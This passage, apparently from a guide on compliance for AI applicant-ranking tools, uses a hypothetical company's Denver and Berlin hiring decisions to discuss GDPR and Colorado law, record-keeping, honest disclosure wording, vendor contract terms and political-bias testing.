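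| You can also complain to the Berlin data protection authority. | Known |

A good letter does not make the decision lawful. Because no person took part, the company also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, and it may struggle to show that rejecting applications unread was necessary. It would be safer to have a recruiter with real authority read every application, though this would help only if the recruiter did more than approve the ranking. The company would then also have to rewrite the letter's third sentence.

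### A one-page record

The company also needs a record that another person could use to check both letters.

| Entry | Basis |
|---|---|
| Denver decision on 14 January 2027, score 54; Berlin decision on 15 January, score 51; pass mark 60. | Known |
| ShiftRank 4.2. Exact instructions, advertisements, CVs, forms and returned scores saved with this record. | Known |
| The Denver recruiter read the CV for about two minutes and had authority to disregard the score. | Known |
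| Nobody read the Berlin application. | Known |
| ShiftRank runs on the developer's model dated 3 November 2026. | Reported by the vendor |
| The vendor has not tested career breaks or CVs in German. | Reported by the vendor |
| Denver test: CV without a break scored higher in 560 of 1,000 pairs (53 to 59 per cent); pass rate 2.4 points higher (0.8 to 4.0). | Measured |
| Denver reruns below 60, out of 50 each: unchanged 41; longer experience 12; no break 39. | Measured |
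| Berlin reruns below 60, out of 50 each: unchanged 47; licence added 9. | Measured |
| How far the score influenced the Denver recruiter. | Unknown |
| Why the model favours CVs without a break. | Unknown |
| Test results expire on 14 April 2027, or earlier if the model, a prompt, an advertisement or the pass mark changes. | Known |

The entry about the recruiter explains the rejection and may also serve as evidence of human review. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the August draft could require organisations to keep evidence that a person exercised independent judgement. Recruiters should write the entry on the day, because by summer they are unlikely to remember a two-minute review from January.

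Colorado requires the company to keep records for at least three years, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The company should store the general test results separately from the Berlin applicant's CV, so that it can delete the CV and keep the results.

### Sentences the company should not write

| Unsafe sentence | Why it is unsafe | What the company could write |
|---|---|---|
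| "The model has no bias." | No test covers every group, job and wording, and the company's own test found a preference. | "We tested ShiftRank 4.2 for one feature, career breaks, and found a preference." |
| "You were rejected because you lack leadership potential." | ShiftRank generated this reason after scoring the CV, and nobody checked it. | "ShiftRank also generated a comment about leadership. We have not verified that this affected your score." |
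| "A person makes every decision." | This is false in Berlin, and in Denver it hides the fact that the recruiter saw the score. | "A recruiter saw your score and read your CV before deciding." |
| "Our vendor guarantees that ShiftRank is fair." | A guarantee is not a test result. | "The vendor reports a test in October 2026. We have not repeated it." |
| "Nobody can explain an AI decision." | The company knows its instructions and can show which changes affected the score. | "We do not know why the model gives experience this weight, but more experience raised your score." |

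A false disclosure can carry more legal risk than an incomplete one. Colorado's act counts job applicants as consumers and treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. The August draft would forbid notices that are "unfair, deceptive, false, or misleading". The attorney general can skip the usual 60-day correction period if a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general planned to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust to the rules. A company that writes "no bias" when it has the 560 result in its files would risk that kind of enforcement.

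Claims to customers carry a similar risk. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of advertising its product as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. The settlement barred the company from making such claims unless it had competent and reliable tests to support them. ShiftRank's vendor would face the same problem if it advertised a "bias-free" ranking, and so could the logistics company if it repeated the claim on its careers page.

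The Berlin applicant is less likely to rely on consumer law, because he is not buying anything from the company. But the GDPR entitles him to an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied, so a false explanation would not satisfy that right. He could also use a false statement to attack the company's credibility in a discrimination case.

### Contract terms that secure the missing information

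The company will find it easier to get information from the vendor before it signs the contract than after an applicant complains. The EU's model clauses for buying AI are a useful starting point. They are voluntary and written for public bodies, but a private employer can borrow from them. The version for high-risk systems requires the vendor to help the buyer explain individual results. The clauses don't cover matters such as payment and liability, so a buyer attaches them to a normal contract.

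The logistics company would want at least these terms:

| Subject | Term to ask for |
|---|---|
| Fixed version | The vendor keeps the same model, prompt and settings until the company has filled each vacancy. |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change that could affect scores, including a change of underlying model. |
| Test access | The company may submit artificial CVs to the live configuration and show the results to applicants and regulators. |
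| Logs | The vendor records the model version, full prompt, input and score for each application and lets the company export them. |
| Individual explanations | The vendor supplies the principal factors behind a score within five working days and describes how it identified them. |
| Developer's documents | The vendor obtains the model's documents and use policy and passes on new versions. |
| Withheld information | The vendor names what it has withheld, gives the legal reason and supplies a usable substitute. |

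Pinning the model version keeps a test result valid for longer. The vendor can promise this only while the developer still offers that model, so the contract should also give the company time to test a replacement. Colorado's act requires notice of material updates only "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change. The vendor may give that notice in public release notes if it tells each customer directly that the notes have been published. A month's notice would give the company time to repeat the test on the 1,000 pairs before new applicants depend on the result.

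The five-day limit follows from the company's own deadlines, since the company can't answer an applicant within 15 days if the vendor takes a month. Under the October draft, employers also had to name the sources of personal data and were presumed to know which sources their vendors used. Crenshaw called this unworkable for employers with complex supply chains, and a large recruiter might struggle to trace every data broker. The logistics company can avoid the problem by forbidding ShiftRank to add outside data.

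The term on withheld information follows the August draft, which would require a vendor that invoked trade secrecy to cite its legal authority and meet its duties in another way. The company should also attach the vendor's brochures and sales presentations to the contract. The EU AI Act defines a product's intended purpose partly by its promotional materials, so a brochure advertising ShiftRank for "fair, fast hiring" would make it harder for the vendor to argue later that it never meant the product for recruitment.

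These terms will not help much if a supplier forbids the use. If the model developer's policy prohibits employment decisions unless a person reviews each one, the Denver process might comply, but the Berlin process would not. In the EU, a clear ban on high-risk uses can release a supplier from its duty to help a company that turns a general system into a hiring tool. In Colorado, a developer that never offered its technology for these decisions owes the employer no documents and is not liable under the act for the employer's discrimination. The act usually cancels contract terms that make the employer cover the developer's legal costs from discrimination claims, but such a developer can keep one if it has met any documentation duties it has.

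The company should read both the vendor's and the developer's policies before it signs, and ask the vendor to confirm in writing that both policies allow applicant ranking the way each office does it. If the vendor will not confirm this, the company should choose another product.

### If the vendor sells ShiftRank to a federal agency

Suppose the vendor also sells ShiftRank to a US federal agency that wants to rank its applicants. The vendor can send the agency the same kinds of basic documents that the logistics company would send for its freight assistant, but the agency may also ask for bias tests.

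The career-break test would tell the agency nothing about political bias. The vendor could prepare another 1,000 pairs in which one applicant has volunteered for a Democratic campaign and the other for a Republican one. If the Democratic volunteer scores higher in 507 pairs, the 95 per cent interval is about 48 to 54 per cent, which includes an even split. The vendor could then write:

| Sentence in the vendor's statement | Basis |
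|---|---|
| ShiftRank 4.2 runs on another company's language model, and we added a prompt that tells it to compare CVs with the job advertisement. | Known |
| The model's developer reports its own tests of political bias, which we attach. | Reported by the developer |
| In our test of 1,000 pairs, the Democratic volunteer scored higher in 507 and the Republican volunteer in 493, a difference that chance could easily explain. | Measured |
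| We do not know whether the product would show a preference on other political cues or after a model update. | Unknown |

The vendor should not write that ShiftRank is politically neutral, because a test of this size would miss a 55 to 45 preference about one time in eight and would usually miss a much smaller one. Vought advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product under contract, so the vendor should expect to update the statement. Agencies may use these disclosures to compare competing bids if they announce this in advance, which gives a vendor a commercial reason to run the test before anyone asks.
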